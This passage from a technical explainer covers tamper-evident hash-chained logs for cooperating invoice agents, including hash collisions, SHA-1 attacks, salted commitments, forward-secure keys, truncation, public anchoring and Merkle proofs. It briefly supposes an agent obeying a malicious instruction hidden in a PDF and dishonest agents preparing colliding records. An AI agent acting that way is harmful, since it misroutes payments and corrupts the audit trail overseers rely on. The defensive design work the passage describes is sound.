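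1. Compare the last inputs to the hash function, $(h_{r-1}, m_r)$ and $(h'_{s-1}, m'_s)$. Both hash to the head. If they differ, they are a collision.
2. If they are the same, the last records are equal, and so are the digests before them. Move back one record in each chain and repeat the comparison.
3. If the chains have the same length and no comparison finds a difference, every record is equal and the chains are identical.
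4. If the lengths differ and no comparison finds a difference, the shorter chain runs out first. At that point $h_0 = h'_{s-r}$, which means that $H(h'_{s-r-1}, m'_{s-r}) = h_0$. The longer chain therefore contains an input that hashes to the genesis value, which is a preimage.

Two different chains with the same head always contain either a collision or a preimage of the genesis value. A program could extract whichever is present in one pass and publish it as evidence that the hash function has failed.

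Sequence numbers rule out the preimage case. If each record contains its position, and the verifier checks that the positions run from 1 without gaps, the last records of two chains of different lengths contain different numbers. If both chains end in the same digest, their last records are different inputs with the same digest, which is a collision. Hash functions such as SHA-256 include the message length for the same reason, and Kelsey and Schneier note that the security proof for these functions depends on it.

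A suitable genesis value also prevents anyone from adding a record to the front of the chain. Empty text and null are both safe, because SHA-256 can never produce either as a digest. The digest of a real record is unsafe, because anyone who knew that record could add it before the first one.

Numbering the records also helps in long chains. Kelsey and Schneier mention an attack by Ralph Merkle in which the attacker can match any one of $2^k$ digests, which takes only about $2^{n-k}$ trials. In a chain without numbers, a forger could look for a new first record with the same digest as any later one, then drop the records in between. At 10,000 records a day, a year's chain contains about $2^{22}$ digests to match. This reduces the work from $2^{256}$ to $2^{234}$ trials for SHA-256, which makes no practical difference. With 64-bit digests it would fall to $2^{42}$ trials, or about half an hour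 on a K80 card at SHA-1 speed. If the records are numbered, dropping any of them leaves a gap, so each trial can match only one digest.

If honest agents wrote the whole original chain, a forger needs a second preimage of a record someone else wrote, or a preimage of the genesis value if the records aren't numbered. But if the forger wrote even one of the original records, it may have prepared two versions of that record with the same hash, which is a collision. Because agents from different companies write to the same chain, designers should assume that some agents are dishonest and choose a collision-resistant function.

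### The toy chain fails

In the toy chain, where $h_i = (7h_{i-1} + m_i) \bmod 101$, the messages 12, 5, 9 and 3 gave the digests 12, 89, 26 and 84. Suppose a forger again changes the first message, and so the first digest, to 13. To get the second digest back to 89, the forger needs a second message $m$ for which $7 \times 13 + m$ leaves a remainder of 89 when divided by 101. The message 99 works, because $7 \times 13 + 99 = 190$ and $190 - 101 = 89$.

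The rest of the chain stays the same, so the forged messages 13, 99, 9 and 3 lead to the original head, 84. Verification succeeds even if the verifier has a trusted copy of the head. If you walk back from 84, the first difference is at the second record, where the inputs (12, 5) and (13, 99) both give 89.

The forger found that second preimage with one subtraction, but no comparable shortcut is known for SHA-256. A forger could change the amount in A's record and then try different comments in B's record, hoping to reproduce B's old digest, but each comment would have a 1 in $2^{256}$ chance of working.

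The toy chain would be insecure even with a perfect hash function, because it has only 101 possible digests. Finding a second preimage would take about 101 trials, and finding a collision about 13.

### How SHA-1 failed

SHA-1 has lost its collision resistance, but nobody has published a practical way to find preimages or second preimages for it. NIST adopted the function in 1995. In 2005, a team led by the cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang described a collision attack that would take about $2^{69}$ trials instead of $2^{80}$. NIST deprecated SHA-1 in 2011 and banned it from digital signatures at the end of 2013. Many companies kept using it anyway. Stevens and colleagues say this was partly because nobody had yet found an actual collision.

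Stevens and colleagues found a SHA-1 collision in 2017. The work was equivalent to $2^{63.1}$ SHA-1 computations and took about 6,500 CPU years and 100 GPU years. They estimated that renting the hardware for the second, more expensive phase alone would cost 560,000 dollars at Amazon's list price, or 110,000 dollars at its lower prices for spare capacity.

"The First Collision for Full SHA-1" presents two PDF files with the same SHA-1 digest but different pictures. Both files had to begin with the same bytes, so this was not a chosen-prefix collision. Each file contains the data for both pictures, and the files differ only in two short blocks that determine which picture a PDF viewer displays. The same trick could work on an agent that reads invoices as PDFs.

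Leurent and Peyrin followed in 2020 with the first chosen-prefix collision for SHA-1. They rented 900 graphics cards for two months for $75,000, a cost they attributed partly to high prices and wasted time. They estimated that a repeat would cost $45,000 and an ordinary collision $11,000.

They used it to create two identity certificates with the same digest for PGP, a system for encrypting and signing email. One certificate had the victim's name, and the other had the attacker's name and picture. If a third party signed the attacker's certificate, the attacker could copy the signature to the victim's. The bookkeeping firm could move C's approval from one invoice to another in the same way. Git has a similar weakness because a signed commit is essentially a signature on a SHA-1 digest. Its developers have added software that detects known kinds of collision attack.

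Leurent and Peyrin concluded that SHA-1 signatures offer virtually no security in practice. In a message to a cryptography mailing list, *Recent improvements on SHA-1 attacks*, Gutmann (2020) objected that this was true only where an attacker has two months and tens of thousands of dollars to prepare a forgery. The objection is fair, but the time requirement wouldn't protect a chain with a fixed genesis value, because A could have two months to prepare. Forging an invoice for 4,200 euros wouldn't repay the cost, but forging one for several hundred thousand would.

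Attackers have already used collisions in other hash functions. Flame, an espionage program found in the Middle East in 2012, used a forged signature to infect Windows computers. According to Stevens and colleagues, the forgery relied on a secret chosen-prefix attack on MD5, an older hash function. Ordinary MD5 collisions now take so little computation that a decent smartphone can find them.

In December 2022, NIST told users to phase out SHA-1 by 31 December 2030. Its transition plan still allows SHA-1 after that date for handling data protected earlier, because NIST expects this may be necessary. An old SHA-1 chain is still good evidence that nobody has altered an honest agent's record, but it is weaker evidence when the record's author could have prepared two versions with the same hash. The company can rehash the old records with SHA-256 and store the new head safely. This protects the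 records from that day on, but it can't show which version was the original.

### Shortened digests and quantum computers

Developers sometimes shorten digests to save space or make them easier to read. A SHA-256 digest cut to 16 hexadecimal characters has only 64 bits, so it no longer has the strength of the full function.

| Length kept | Second preimage | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| 8 characters (32 bits) | $2^{32}$ trials | $2^{16}$ trials |
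| 16 characters (64 bits) | $2^{64}$ trials | $2^{32}$ trials |
| 32 characters (128 bits) | $2^{128}$ trials | $2^{64}$ trials |
| 64 characters (256 bits) | $2^{256}$ trials | $2^{128}$ trials |

A 64-bit digest therefore gives almost no protection against an author who prepares two versions with the same digest. A K80 card computes $2^{32}$ SHA-1 digests in about two seconds, and SHA-256 isn't slow enough to prevent the attack. Leurent and Peyrin estimated in 2020 that $2^{64}$ operations cost less than 100,000 dollars. That many operations would be enough to find a second preimage for a 64-bit digest, or a collision for a 128-bit one. Software can show people a short digest for convenience, but it should store and compare all 256 bits.

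A large quantum computer would also reduce the work these attacks take. Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, could find a preimage or second preimage in about $2^{n/2}$ steps, or $2^{128}$ for SHA-256. The steps have to run one after another, so a hundred machines would be only about ten times as fast as one. The quantum algorithm of Brassard, Høyer and Tapp could find a collision in about $2^{n/3}$ steps, or roughly $2^{85}$ for SHA-256, but it needs an enormous quantum memory and may never beat ordinary computers in practice. SHA-256 therefore seems a reasonable choice even for records that must last decades, and a designer who wants more margin can use SHA-384 or SHA-512.

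### Digests of guessable content

It is impossible to reconstruct a long, unpredictable message from its hash alone. NIST's 2022 announcement also makes this claim about messages in general, but many of the values that agents exchange, such as invoice amounts, are easy to guess. The formal definition of preimage resistance doesn't cover these values because it assumes a message drawn at random from a huge set.

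An amount below 10,000 dollars, written to the cent, has a million possible values, so anyone who sees its digest can hash all of them and look for a match. Stevens and colleagues measured about ten million SHA-1 computations a second on a single processor core, so the search would take around a tenth of a second. A German bank account number has ten digits, and an attacker who knows the bank could try all ten billion possibilities in about five seconds on a K80 card.

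Hashing the whole record makes guessing harder only if the attacker doesn't know the other fields. An employee of the supplier may know everything except the discount the company negotiated. Including the previous digest doesn't help either, because anyone who can read the log can read that digest. Any format that publishes digests in place of data to protect privacy has this problem.

The solution is to add a random value, called a salt, to the content before hashing it:

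$$c = H(\text{salt}, m)$$

The result is called a commitment. Because the 256-bit salt is secret, someone who guesses the right amount can't confirm it. The company later reveals the amount and the salt to an auditor, who recomputes $c$. Collision resistance prevents the company from revealing a different amount that fits the same commitment.

The salt for an invoice amount has to stay secret until the company reveals the amount, since an attacker who knew the salt could include it in each of the million guesses. A website can store password salts openly, because their main purpose is to stop attackers from using one precomputed table against every user. Each invoice field also needs a new salt. Otherwise, revealing the salt for the amount would let the auditor guess the account number too.

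Salts can also make it easier to erase data. If the chain contains only the commitment, the company can delete the amount and its salt, and the chain will still pass verification. Nobody can then recover the amount by guessing. But if the company deletes the salt by accident, it can no longer prove what the amount was.

A single secret key can replace the separate salts. The recorder computes a MAC over each field and its record number, and the company has to protect only that key. The recorder should use HMAC, the standard way to build a MAC from a hash function, rather than hash the key followed by the data. With SHA-256, someone who knows the digest and length of that combined input can compute a valid digest for a longer one without knowing the key.

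Anyone who has the key can test guesses for every field it covers, so an outside auditor, who needs the key to check even one amount, could use it to test guesses for all the others. Some systems use a one-way function to replace the key after each record, which limits what someone who steals the key can do to earlier records. Separate salts are better when the company expects to reveal some fields to outsiders and keep others private.

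## Rewriting or cutting off a chain, and keys that limit the damage

A holder who can replace the whole chain, including its head, can change a message and recompute the digests without breaking the hash function. Changing the first message of the toy chain to 13 and recomputing gave the digests 13, 96, 75 and 23. Every link in the new chain is correct, so only a copy of the old head, 84, exposes the change.

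SHA-256 doesn't stop the holder of a chain from rewriting it, because the holder can run the same program as the recorder and recompute a year of records in minutes. A chain with no secret and no copy of its head hash kept elsewhere therefore proves only that its records are consistent with one another, which they would be even if someone had written them all today.

Some recent papers on agents acknowledge this weakness. Gutiérrez (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, proposes a hash-linked log for agents that criticise one another's answers, and warns that an adversary who controls the storage can alter an entry and recompute every later hash. Each agent also signs its entry together with the previous digest, so the adversary would need the signing keys of the agents that wrote the altered entry and all later ones. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes software that screens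 AI agents' genetic designs for biosecurity risks. The same administrator controls its log and its verifier, so its chain detects accidental damage and tampering by people without special access, but not a rewrite by someone with full control. An employee who edited a row of the payments table but couldn't recompute the later rows would still leave a detectable mismatch.

### Cutting off the end

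Removing the last records is easier than rewriting, since there is nothing to recompute. As in the toy chain, the remaining records still pass every link check. *BioFirewall* states the general rule that every prefix of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. A verifier therefore can't tell a truncated log from one that was always shorter.

In the invoice example, the last record is D's payment. Without it, the company's log shows an approved but unpaid invoice, and someone may tell D to pay it again. An intruder also has the most to hide at the end of a log. Ma and Tsudik (2008), in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, point out that an intruder will naturally want to delete the entries from just before the break-in.

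Numbering the records doesn't reveal whether some have been cut off the end. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that decides which tools an agent may use, gives each decision in its log a sequence number, and its verifier reports any gap. But if someone removes the last of four records, records 1 to 3 still have no gap. To detect the removal, the verifier needs to get the total number of records from outside the log. *BioFirewall*'s verifier accepts a head and a record count that someone has stored separately.

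A closing record can mark the end of a finished log, so that a log without one looks suspicious. This doesn't help while the log is still open, and an invoice may wait weeks for approval. In a chain without a secret, whoever holds the log can also remove D's payment and write a new closing record right after C's approval.

Another method is to authenticate the log's length. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026), which concerns agents that work in a repeating loop, adds a checkpoint on every pass. The checkpoint authenticates the latest digest and the number of records so far, so a log with fewer records fails the comparison. Records written after the last checkpoint, at most one pass's worth, are not protected this way. The verifier has to keep the newest checkpoint itself, because a holder that stores the checkpoints can delete the newest one along with the records and present an older one.

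### One secret key

A secret key stops a holder who doesn't have it from recomputing the chain. The recorder can compute a MAC over each digest and store it with the record:

$$z_i = \mathrm{MAC}_k(h_i)$$

An employee who changes a bank account number in the database can then work out the new digests but not the new tags.

But as with any MAC, anyone who can check the chain can also forge it. If the company gives D the key so that D can check invoices before paying, D can also write a record in which C approved 42,000 euros. Giving the key to an auditor adds another possible forger, and if a false record turns up, the tags can't show which key holder wrote it.

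Quadri lists a compromised operator who modifies old records among the threats that KYA's chain detects, but also assumes a trusted operator who holds a key for each customer and task. An operator with the key can recompute every tag, so the chain protects old records only from someone who can edit the database but doesn't have the key. Quadri acknowledges that only the operator can verify the evidence in KYA's first version, and plans a notarised version for outsiders.

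The recorder needs the key for every record, so the key is normally stored on the machine that writes the log. An intruder who takes over that machine can rewrite the chain from its first record, including records made years before the break-in.

### A new key for every record

Changing the key after each record, and destroying the old one, protects the earlier records from such an intruder. Cryptographers call this forward integrity. Ma and Tsudik credit Bellare and Yee with defining it, in a 1997 report. The best-known design is by Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*. The machine that writes the log shares a first key, $k_1$, with a trusted server elsewhere. For record $i$, the recorder then takes these steps:

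1. It computes the digest $h_i = H(h_{i-1}, m_i)$, as in any hash chain.
2. It computes the tag $z_i = \mathrm{MAC}_{k_i}(h_i)$ and stores it with the record.
3. It derives the next key, $k_{i+1} = F(k_i)$, where $F$ is a one-way function.
4. It erases $k_i$.

Unlike the user in Lamport's login scheme, the recorder uses these values in forward order and reveals none of them. The server can compute all the keys from $k_1$ and use them to check every tag.

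Suppose an intruder takes over the company's recorder just after it has written B's record, the second of four, and moved on to $k_3$. The intruder finds two records, their tags and $k_3$.

- The intruder can't change the account number in A's record without leaving a tag that doesn't match. The new digest would need a new tag under $k_1$, and getting $k_1$ from $k_3$ means running $F$ backwards.
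- Nor can the intruder alter B's record, swap the two, or insert another between them.
- From the third record on, the intruder can write anything, with valid tags. This includes an approval that C never gave.
- The intruder can delete old records. If one disappears from the middle, the server will find that the later tags don't fit their positions.

Schneier and Kelsey note that no cryptographic method can prevent deletion. Preventing it requires hardware that can't erase data, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout.

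An intruder who arrives after the recorder has tagged B's record but before it has erased $k_2$ can still change that record. A record that the software hasn't yet tagged has no protection. *Faster Yet Safer* (Hoang, Wu and Yuan) reports that an attack published in 2020 broke every secure logging system except one called KennyLoggings. The attack removed evidence of the break-in from memory before the logging software could protect it.

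Schneier and Kelsey also encrypt each record with a key derived from that record's authentication key, so the intruder can't read old invoices either. The server can give an auditor the decryption key for one record without revealing the authentication key, which would let the auditor forge the record's tag.

Bellare and Yee's design uses the same key for all the records in a period, numbers them, and ends the period with a record of how many there were. This requires fewer key changes, but an intruder gets a key that works for the whole current period.

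To check the tag on a late record, the server must first derive every earlier key. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) lists this as a practical limitation, though it seems minor for a company's server. At Sharif's estimate of 0.01 milliseconds per hash, deriving a million keys takes ten seconds. To shorten this, the server could save every thousandth key, provided it keeps them secret.

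### Two attacks that remain

Ma and Tsudik found that an intruder can still cut off the end of such a log. If the intruder arrives after all four invoice records and deletes the last two, the first two still have valid tags, and no tag covers the log as a whole. The server will accept the shortened log unless it can check how many records there should be.

The intruder can't continue the shortened log or add a valid closing record, because $k_3$ no longer exists. But the log only has to look idle, which is easy during a quiet period. The recorder could make a gap noticeable by writing records at a fixed rate even when nothing happens. Ma and Tsudik reject this as a waste of the machine's resources, but they had small devices such as medical implants in mind. For a company's payment system, one extra record a minute would use almost no resources.

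They call the other problem delayed detection. In Schneier and Kelsey's design, only the server has the keys. If D wants to check the log before paying, it checks the links itself, then sends the server only the latest digest and tag. Schneier and Kelsey reasoned that a correct tag on the latest digest also authenticates all the records before it.

That reasoning fails after a break-in. In the toy chain, an intruder who breaks in after the second record is written obtains $k_3$. The intruder changes the first message to 13, recomputes the first two digests as 13 and 96, and leaves their old tags in place. The third record, with the message 9, now has the digest 75, and the intruder tags it correctly with $k_3$. D finds every link in order, the server confirms the tag on 75, and D pays. The first two tags don't match the new digests, but nobody has checked them. The server will detect the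 mismatch when it receives the full log and checks every tag, perhaps weeks after the payment.

D could avoid the problem by sending all the digests and tags. At 256 bits each, a digest and a tag add 64 bytes per record, which is trivial for an invoice with four records but comes to 64 megabytes for a log with a million. Schneier and Kelsey were designing for slow connections, and one variant of their protocol has people read the values aloud over the telephone. Agents on the internet have little reason to save those bytes, but the server must be reachable before every payment.

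### A single tag for the whole log

Ma and Tsudik's solution to truncation is to combine the tags into one, which they call a forward-secure sequential aggregate. It starts as the MAC of the first record, and the recorder updates it each time:

$$u_i = H(u_{i-1}, \mathrm{MAC}_{k_i}(m_i))$$

The recorder then erases the key, the separate MAC and the previous aggregate tag. An intruder who breaks in after the fourth record finds only $u_4$. The intruder would need $u_2$ to present the first two records as the whole log, but can't compute it without the erased keys or a way to reverse $H$.

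The intruder can still add false records after the fourth, or destroy everything. In Ma and Tsudik's scheme, the recorder writes an opening record and registers its first keys with the server before the machine goes into use. This registration is evidence that a log must exist, so the server can detect the destruction of a whole log.

Old copies can defeat this protection. If last night's backup contains $u_2$, the intruder can restore it and show the first two records with a valid aggregate tag. Keeping the separate MACs causes the same problem, because anyone can combine the first two into $u_2$, but without them a verifier can't check individual records. Ma and Tsudik have an extension that lets a verifier check individual records and still detect a cut-off chain. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter (2011) say in *Efficient, Compromise Resilient and Append-only Cryptographic Schemes for Secure Audit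 Logging* that the version with signatures doubles the computation for signing and checking.

An aggregate tag saves a lot of space because the log needs only one or two tags, however long it gets. But one damaged record makes the whole check fail, and the failure doesn't show which record is damaged. A company that uses aggregate tags should probably also keep an ordinary hash chain, which would at least help it locate accidental damage.

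With MACs, the people who check the log can also forge it. Ma and Tsudik limit this risk by keeping two aggregate tags with different initial keys, one for inspectors and one for the trusted server. A dishonest inspector can rewrite the log and fool the other inspectors, but can't produce the server's tag. The forgery is detected only when the server checks the log, so the inspector can still exploit the delay.

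Digital signatures remove this problem because the key that checks them can't create them. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) had already used public keys so that checking a log didn't require the key for writing it, but according to Ma and Tsudik, an intruder could still cut off the end of the log. Ma and Tsudik combined changing keys, signatures and aggregation, and timed three such schemes on a 1.73 GHz laptop.

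| Scheme | Signing a record and changing the key | Checking 10,000 records | Broken by Hartung in 2017? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLS-FssAgg | 30 ms | 331 s | No |
| AR-FssAgg | 11.66 ms | 81 s | Yes |
| BM-FssAgg | 5.55 ms | 21 s | Yes |

In *Attacks on Secure Logging Schemes*, Hartung (2017) broke the two faster schemes and LogFAS, which Yavuz and colleagues had designed to make checking take much less computation. All three had published security proofs, in which Hartung found flaws. The slowest scheme in the table is the only one these attacks don't break. A modern computer would run it faster, but checking a log this way still takes far more work than rehashing a plain chain. Most companies are safer using ordinary MACs or signatures and storing the record count somewhere else.

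### When the protection holds

All of these schemes depend on the recorder erasing its old keys. Schneier and Kelsey assume that the machine can delete them irretrievably from short-term memory. This is hard to guarantee on a cloud server, where a copy of the memory may survive in a swap file or a snapshot. If an intruder finds $k_1$ in an old snapshot, changing the key has given no protection.

Software can also get the details wrong. Dörre and Ottenhues analysed journald, the logging system that almost all modern Linux distributions install by default. Its sealing feature is meant to protect past entries even if an attacker takes over the entire system, but they found several vulnerabilities, including one that lets an attacker forge arbitrary past entries without the checking tool detecting it. They attribute the flaws to a gap between the cryptographic model and the way journald uses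 it. A company that relies on such a feature should therefore test it with forged logs.

The first key must stay secret for as long as anyone relies on the log, because whoever has it can derive all the later keys and rewrite the whole log. This applies to both the trusted server and the recorder. With MACs, a dishonest administrator on that server can forge a log that passes every check. The company has therefore moved its trust to another machine, which is worthwhile only if that machine is harder to corrupt.

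The recorder must also be honest when it writes an entry. Kelsey gives this caveat about cryptographic logs in general, in a message that Travis H. (2006) replies to in *Interesting bit of a quote*. If A had already obeyed a malicious instruction in the PDF when it reported the account number, the recorder would tag the thief's account just as it would the supplier's. Schneier and Kelsey guarantee nothing about entries written after an attacker takes control, and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for logging agents that work on long tasks, adopts the same limit.

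To use that boundary, an investigator has to know roughly when the break-in happened, and the log may not show this. Schneier and Kelsey concede that an intruder could keep writing normal-looking records for hours and then fake the evidence of a later attack. An investigator who believed the fake evidence would trust every record from those hours.

The company can limit the damage by sending records to the trusted server more often. Schneier and Kelsey say the designer can adjust how often this happens. If you expect a break-in every minute, the machine should send its records at least once or twice a minute, while a machine that attackers rarely reach can wait longer. Their examples included electronic wallets that only occasionally connected to a bank's computer. They say a machine with a constant, reliable connection can simply send each record as it writes it. The four invoice agents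 are online whenever they work, so changing keys mainly protects their records that are still waiting to be sent, or those that pile up when the connection fails.

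## Keeping the latest hash where the chain's owner cannot change it

A company that controls its log, its keys and the server that checks them can rewrite its whole history unnoticed unless an outsider has a copy of the head. Such a copy is called an anchor. In the invoice example, the easiest anchor takes almost no effort, because the payment provider that runs D only has to record the head it received with C's approval.

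In a dispute, though, the company could claim that the provider invented its note. An anchor is more convincing if someone with no stake in the payment holds it.

### Dating a document without trusting the clerk

Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, looked for a way to date digital documents even if the dating service is dishonest. They started from the laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to insert an entry later. A service could keep a dated copy of every document, but it could also read the documents, lose them, or record a false date to help a customer. Sending only a digest prevents the service from reading the document, and having the service sign the digest together with the time lets customers keep the certificates themselves, but the service can still sign a false date.

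To prevent that, Haber and Stornetta put part of each certificate into the next one. Certificate number $n$ is

$$C_n = (n,\; t_n,\; id_n,\; y_n;\; L_n), \qquad L_n = (t_{n-1},\; id_{n-1},\; y_{n-1},\; H(L_{n-1}))$$

where $t_n$ is the time, $id_n$ the customer, $y_n$ the digest of the document and $L_n$ the link to the previous certificate. When the next request arrives, the service also tells the customer who made it. Anyone who doubts the certificate can ask that next customer for theirs, check that it contains the doubted digest, and carry on to the customer after that.

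The service can't insert a document into last week's sequence, because last week's customers already have their certificates. It also can't date a document to next week, because the requests that will come just before it haven't arrived yet. According to Haber and Stornetta, the only fraud left is to invent a chain of fake certificates so long that anyone who doubts it gives up checking.

Publishing the latest hash makes it much harder for the chain's owner to change it. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) suggested printing it in newspaper advertisements, which libraries in many places would keep on microfilm. The company Surety has used these ideas since 1995, according to *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2020). That post includes photographs of Haber with the current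 hash circled in the New York Times. A public ledger such as Bitcoin or Ethereum can replace the newspaper, because thousands of independently run computers keep copies of it and it takes new entries around the clock.

### What an anchor dates

If the head that covers all four invoice records appears in a public ledger at noon on Tuesday, the records existed in exactly that form by then. As with any digest, this doesn't show that they are recent, true or complete.

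The anchor also does not show that these were the first or only records of the invoice. The company could anchor two chains on Tuesday, one in which C approved the payment and one in which C refused it, and later produce whichever suits it. Anyone who relies on anchors therefore needs to know beforehand where the company publishes them and that it publishes only one series.

To show that a record is no older than a certain time, the recorder can include something nobody could have known earlier, such as the latest digest in a public ledger. An anchor then shows that the record existed by a later time. Haber and Stornetta point out that this dates an event to a narrow period only if timestamping is part of the event. For example, a payment system could send money only after an anchor covers the approval.

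Anchors are less reliable as evidence of the order in which agents acted. If B and E each send their own digests to a ledger, network delays and fees may cause the ledger to record E's first even though B acted first. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* therefore recommends that a gateway number and link the records before anything goes to the ledger.

Anchors can also remain valid after the cryptography behind them is broken. Bayer and colleagues show that a customer can renew an old timestamp by submitting the document and its certificate together to a newer method before the old method is broken. Haber and Stornetta had proposed renewing the certificate alone. That fails if someone learns to find collisions in the old hash function, because the certificate could then match two documents. A company that rehashes an old SHA-1 chain should likewise include the old head and its anchor.

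### How much can still be rewritten

An anchor protects only the records that came before it. If agents write $r$ records a minute and the company anchors every $T$ minutes, up to

$$r \times T$$

records have no anchor just before the next one. At 30 records a minute and one anchor every ten minutes, that is 300 records. With four records per invoice and 4,200 euros per invoice, someone who takes over the log at the worst moment could rewrite the history of 75 payments worth 315,000 euros.

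The real window is slightly longer, since an anchor counts only once the ledger has permanently accepted it. If acceptance takes two minutes, the maximum rises to 360 records. It rises further if the ledger is unavailable or a dishonest operator holds back an anchor. *Agent Flight Recorder* suggests monitoring for late anchors, which helps only if someone outside the company does it.

Shorter intervals between anchors cost more. *Agent Flight Recorder* measured how much computation an anchor needs on a test network and estimated the fees from assumed prices. An anchor would cost about $6.89 on Ethereum itself and about 0.23 cents on a layer-2 network, which bundles many transactions before settling them on Ethereum. For 30 records a minute, those estimates give the following daily costs.

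| Time between anchors | Records exposed | Anchors a day | Ethereum, per day | Layer 2, per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 30 | 1,440 | $9,914 | $3.30 |
| 10 minutes | 300 | 144 | $991 | $0.33 |
| 1 hour | 1,800 | 24 | $165 | $0.06 |
| 1 day | 43,200 | 1 | $6.89 | less than $0.01 |

Fees and exchange rates vary a lot, so only the rough proportions matter. At layer-2 prices, there is little reason to wait an hour between anchors. Many layer-2 networks depend on a single operator to put transactions in order. That operator can delay an anchor but can't undo those the network has already settled.

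A fixed interval also treats every record alike. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* proposes anchoring approvals, privilege changes and external actions immediately, and routine messages in batches. This suits the invoice agents because, if D pays only after an anchor covers C's approval, nobody can rewrite that approval after the payment, however long other records wait to be anchored.

#### Places to put an anchor

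A public ledger is only one option. Cowles (2026), in *Write-once Append-only Receipt Digests (WARD)*, a draft protocol for witnessing agents' logs, compares several places to publish heads:

- A signed tag in a Git repository is easy to set up, but the repository's administrator can delete or replace it. Only someone who already knew about the tag would notice.
- Cloud storage with a retention lock prevents deletion for a set period.
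- A timestamping authority signs the head with the time, so the verifier has to trust the authority and its key.
- A transparency service adds the head to a public log that outsiders can inspect.

Cowles also recommends a warning whenever an expected anchor is missing. Otherwise, deleting an inconvenient anchor would work as well as forging one.

According to *Agent Flight Recorder*, a public ledger is worth its cost mainly when companies in a dispute haven't agreed on an intermediary in advance. Write-once storage is enough for an internal audit, and a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler for two companies that already share an auditor. That seems right, although a ledger still requires some agreement. The verifier has to know which ledger account belongs to the company, because otherwise the company could keep a second account with a different history.

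#### What outsiders can learn

An anchor contains a digest and no invoice data. Guessable values still need salts, because outsiders can take as long as they like to test every possibility against a digest on a public ledger. The timing and number of anchors may also reveal how busy the company is, unless it anchors on a fixed schedule.

An auditor also needs the records themselves, which the ledger doesn't store. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, each record has its own encryption key, so the company can let an auditor read three records out of a thousand. The keys for a batch all derive from one batch key, so a court that obtains that key can read the whole batch.

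### One root for many records

Bayer and colleagues worried that "an immense flood of banal transactions" would be of no historical interest, so they combined many documents into one value worth publishing. They used a Merkle tree, which VCT also uses for branching conversations. A thousand companies could put their latest hashes into one tree and share the fee for anchoring its root. OpenTimestamps, a free service, combines hashes this way and anchors the root in Bitcoin.

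A small tree shows how the proofs work. In it, the records of A, B, C and D have the digests 12, 5, 9 and 3. The insecure function from the toy chain combines two digests by multiplying the left one by 7, adding the right one, and keeping the remainder when the sum is divided by 101.

- A and B: 7 × 12 + 5 = 89
- C and D: 7 × 9 + 3 = 66
- Root: 7 × 89 + 66 = 689, which leaves 83

#### Proving that a record is in the log

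An inclusion proof shows that a record is one of those used to compute a given root. Suppose an auditor has the root, 83, from an anchor and wants to check whether C's approval is among them.

1. The auditor hashes C's record and gets 9.
2. The company supplies D's digest, 3, and states that it goes on the right. The auditor computes 7 × 9 + 3 = 66.
3. The company supplies 89, which goes on the left. The auditor computes 7 × 89 + 66 = 689, which leaves 83.
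4. The result matches the anchored root, so C's record was in the log.

The auditor has seen none of the other three records. Each step doubles the number of records covered, and $2^{20}$ is slightly more than a million, so a proof for one record among a million takes about 20 digests. With SHA-256, that is 640 bytes. In a plain chain, the auditor would need every record from C's onwards, or at least each record's digest, to reach the head.

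Records and pairs of digests in the tree should have different tags when hashed, or a forger could pass off a pair of digests as a record. The tree also needs a safe rule for when the records don't fill it. *Agent Flight Recorder* repeats the last digest, so a list of three records has the same root as the same list with the third record repeated. Its records contain sequence numbers, which expose the repetition if the verifier checks them.

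#### Proving that the log has only grown

A consistency proof shows that a later root covers all the records under an earlier one, unchanged and in the same places. Before D paid, the log had three records. If the empty fourth place counts as 0, the right-hand pair was 7 × 9 + 0 = 63. The calculation for the root was then 7 × 89 + 63 = 686, which leaves a remainder of 80. The auditor wrote down 80 as the root and now sees a root of 83.

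1. The company sends three digests: 89 for A and B together, 9 for C and 3 for D.
2. The auditor leaves the last place empty and computes 80, the old root.
3. The auditor puts 3 in the last place and computes 83, the new root.

Both calculations use the same 89 and 9, so the first three records can't have changed between the two roots. If the company had replaced C's digest with 4, the new root would be 48. With a secure hash function, no set of digests would then produce both roots. For a million records, this kind of proof needs at most about 40 digests, or 1,280 bytes.

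### Auditors for a log nobody trusts

Consistency proofs are central to the design that Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, proposed for a log run by someone completely untrustworthy. Schneier and Kelsey had assumed an honest recorder that an intruder later takes over. In Crosby and Wallach's model, the log may cheat from the start, and three parties share the work:

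- Clients send records to the log. For each one they get back a signed root, which they must pass on to the auditors immediately.
- The log stores everything and has to supply a proof whenever someone asks.
- Auditors collect roots from many clients and demand consistency proofs between them. At least one auditor must be honest.

Clients have to behave correctly only while they add a record. After that, the auditors have a root that covers the record, so no client can help the log hide it.

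Crosby and Wallach tested a prototype on 80 million entries from system logs. It added 1,750 records a second on one processor core, or 10,500 when other machines made the signatures. A proof that a randomly chosen record was in the log took about 3 kilobytes, compared with 800 megabytes for a hash chain. The speeds depend on the 2009 hardware, but the difference in proof size does not, because it comes from how the two data structures are built.

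A tree has no advantage for four invoice records. It becomes useful when an outside auditor wants to check one invoice in a log that holds a year of payments. Several companies could also share one log, each auditing mainly its own records and sometimes comparing roots with the others.

Crosby and Wallach insist that every root must have some chance of being audited, because a log's operator can safely tamper with anything they know nobody will check. They suggest that auditors can check a random sample to save effort. If an auditor checks one root in a hundred, an operator who cheats 500 times has less than a 1 per cent chance of escaping detection, but one who cheats once has a 99 per cent chance. Random audits are therefore a poor defence against a single large theft, so auditors should check every large payment.

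### Two histories for two readers

A dishonest log operator can keep two versions of the log and show each to a different reader, which is called a split view or equivocation. In the small tree, the company could show D the root 83, for a tree containing C's approval, and show its auditor the root 48, for a tree with a refusal in the same place. Both versions have valid links and valid inclusion proofs. As long as D and the auditor never compare roots, the company can keep adding to both versions, with a valid consistency proof at every step.

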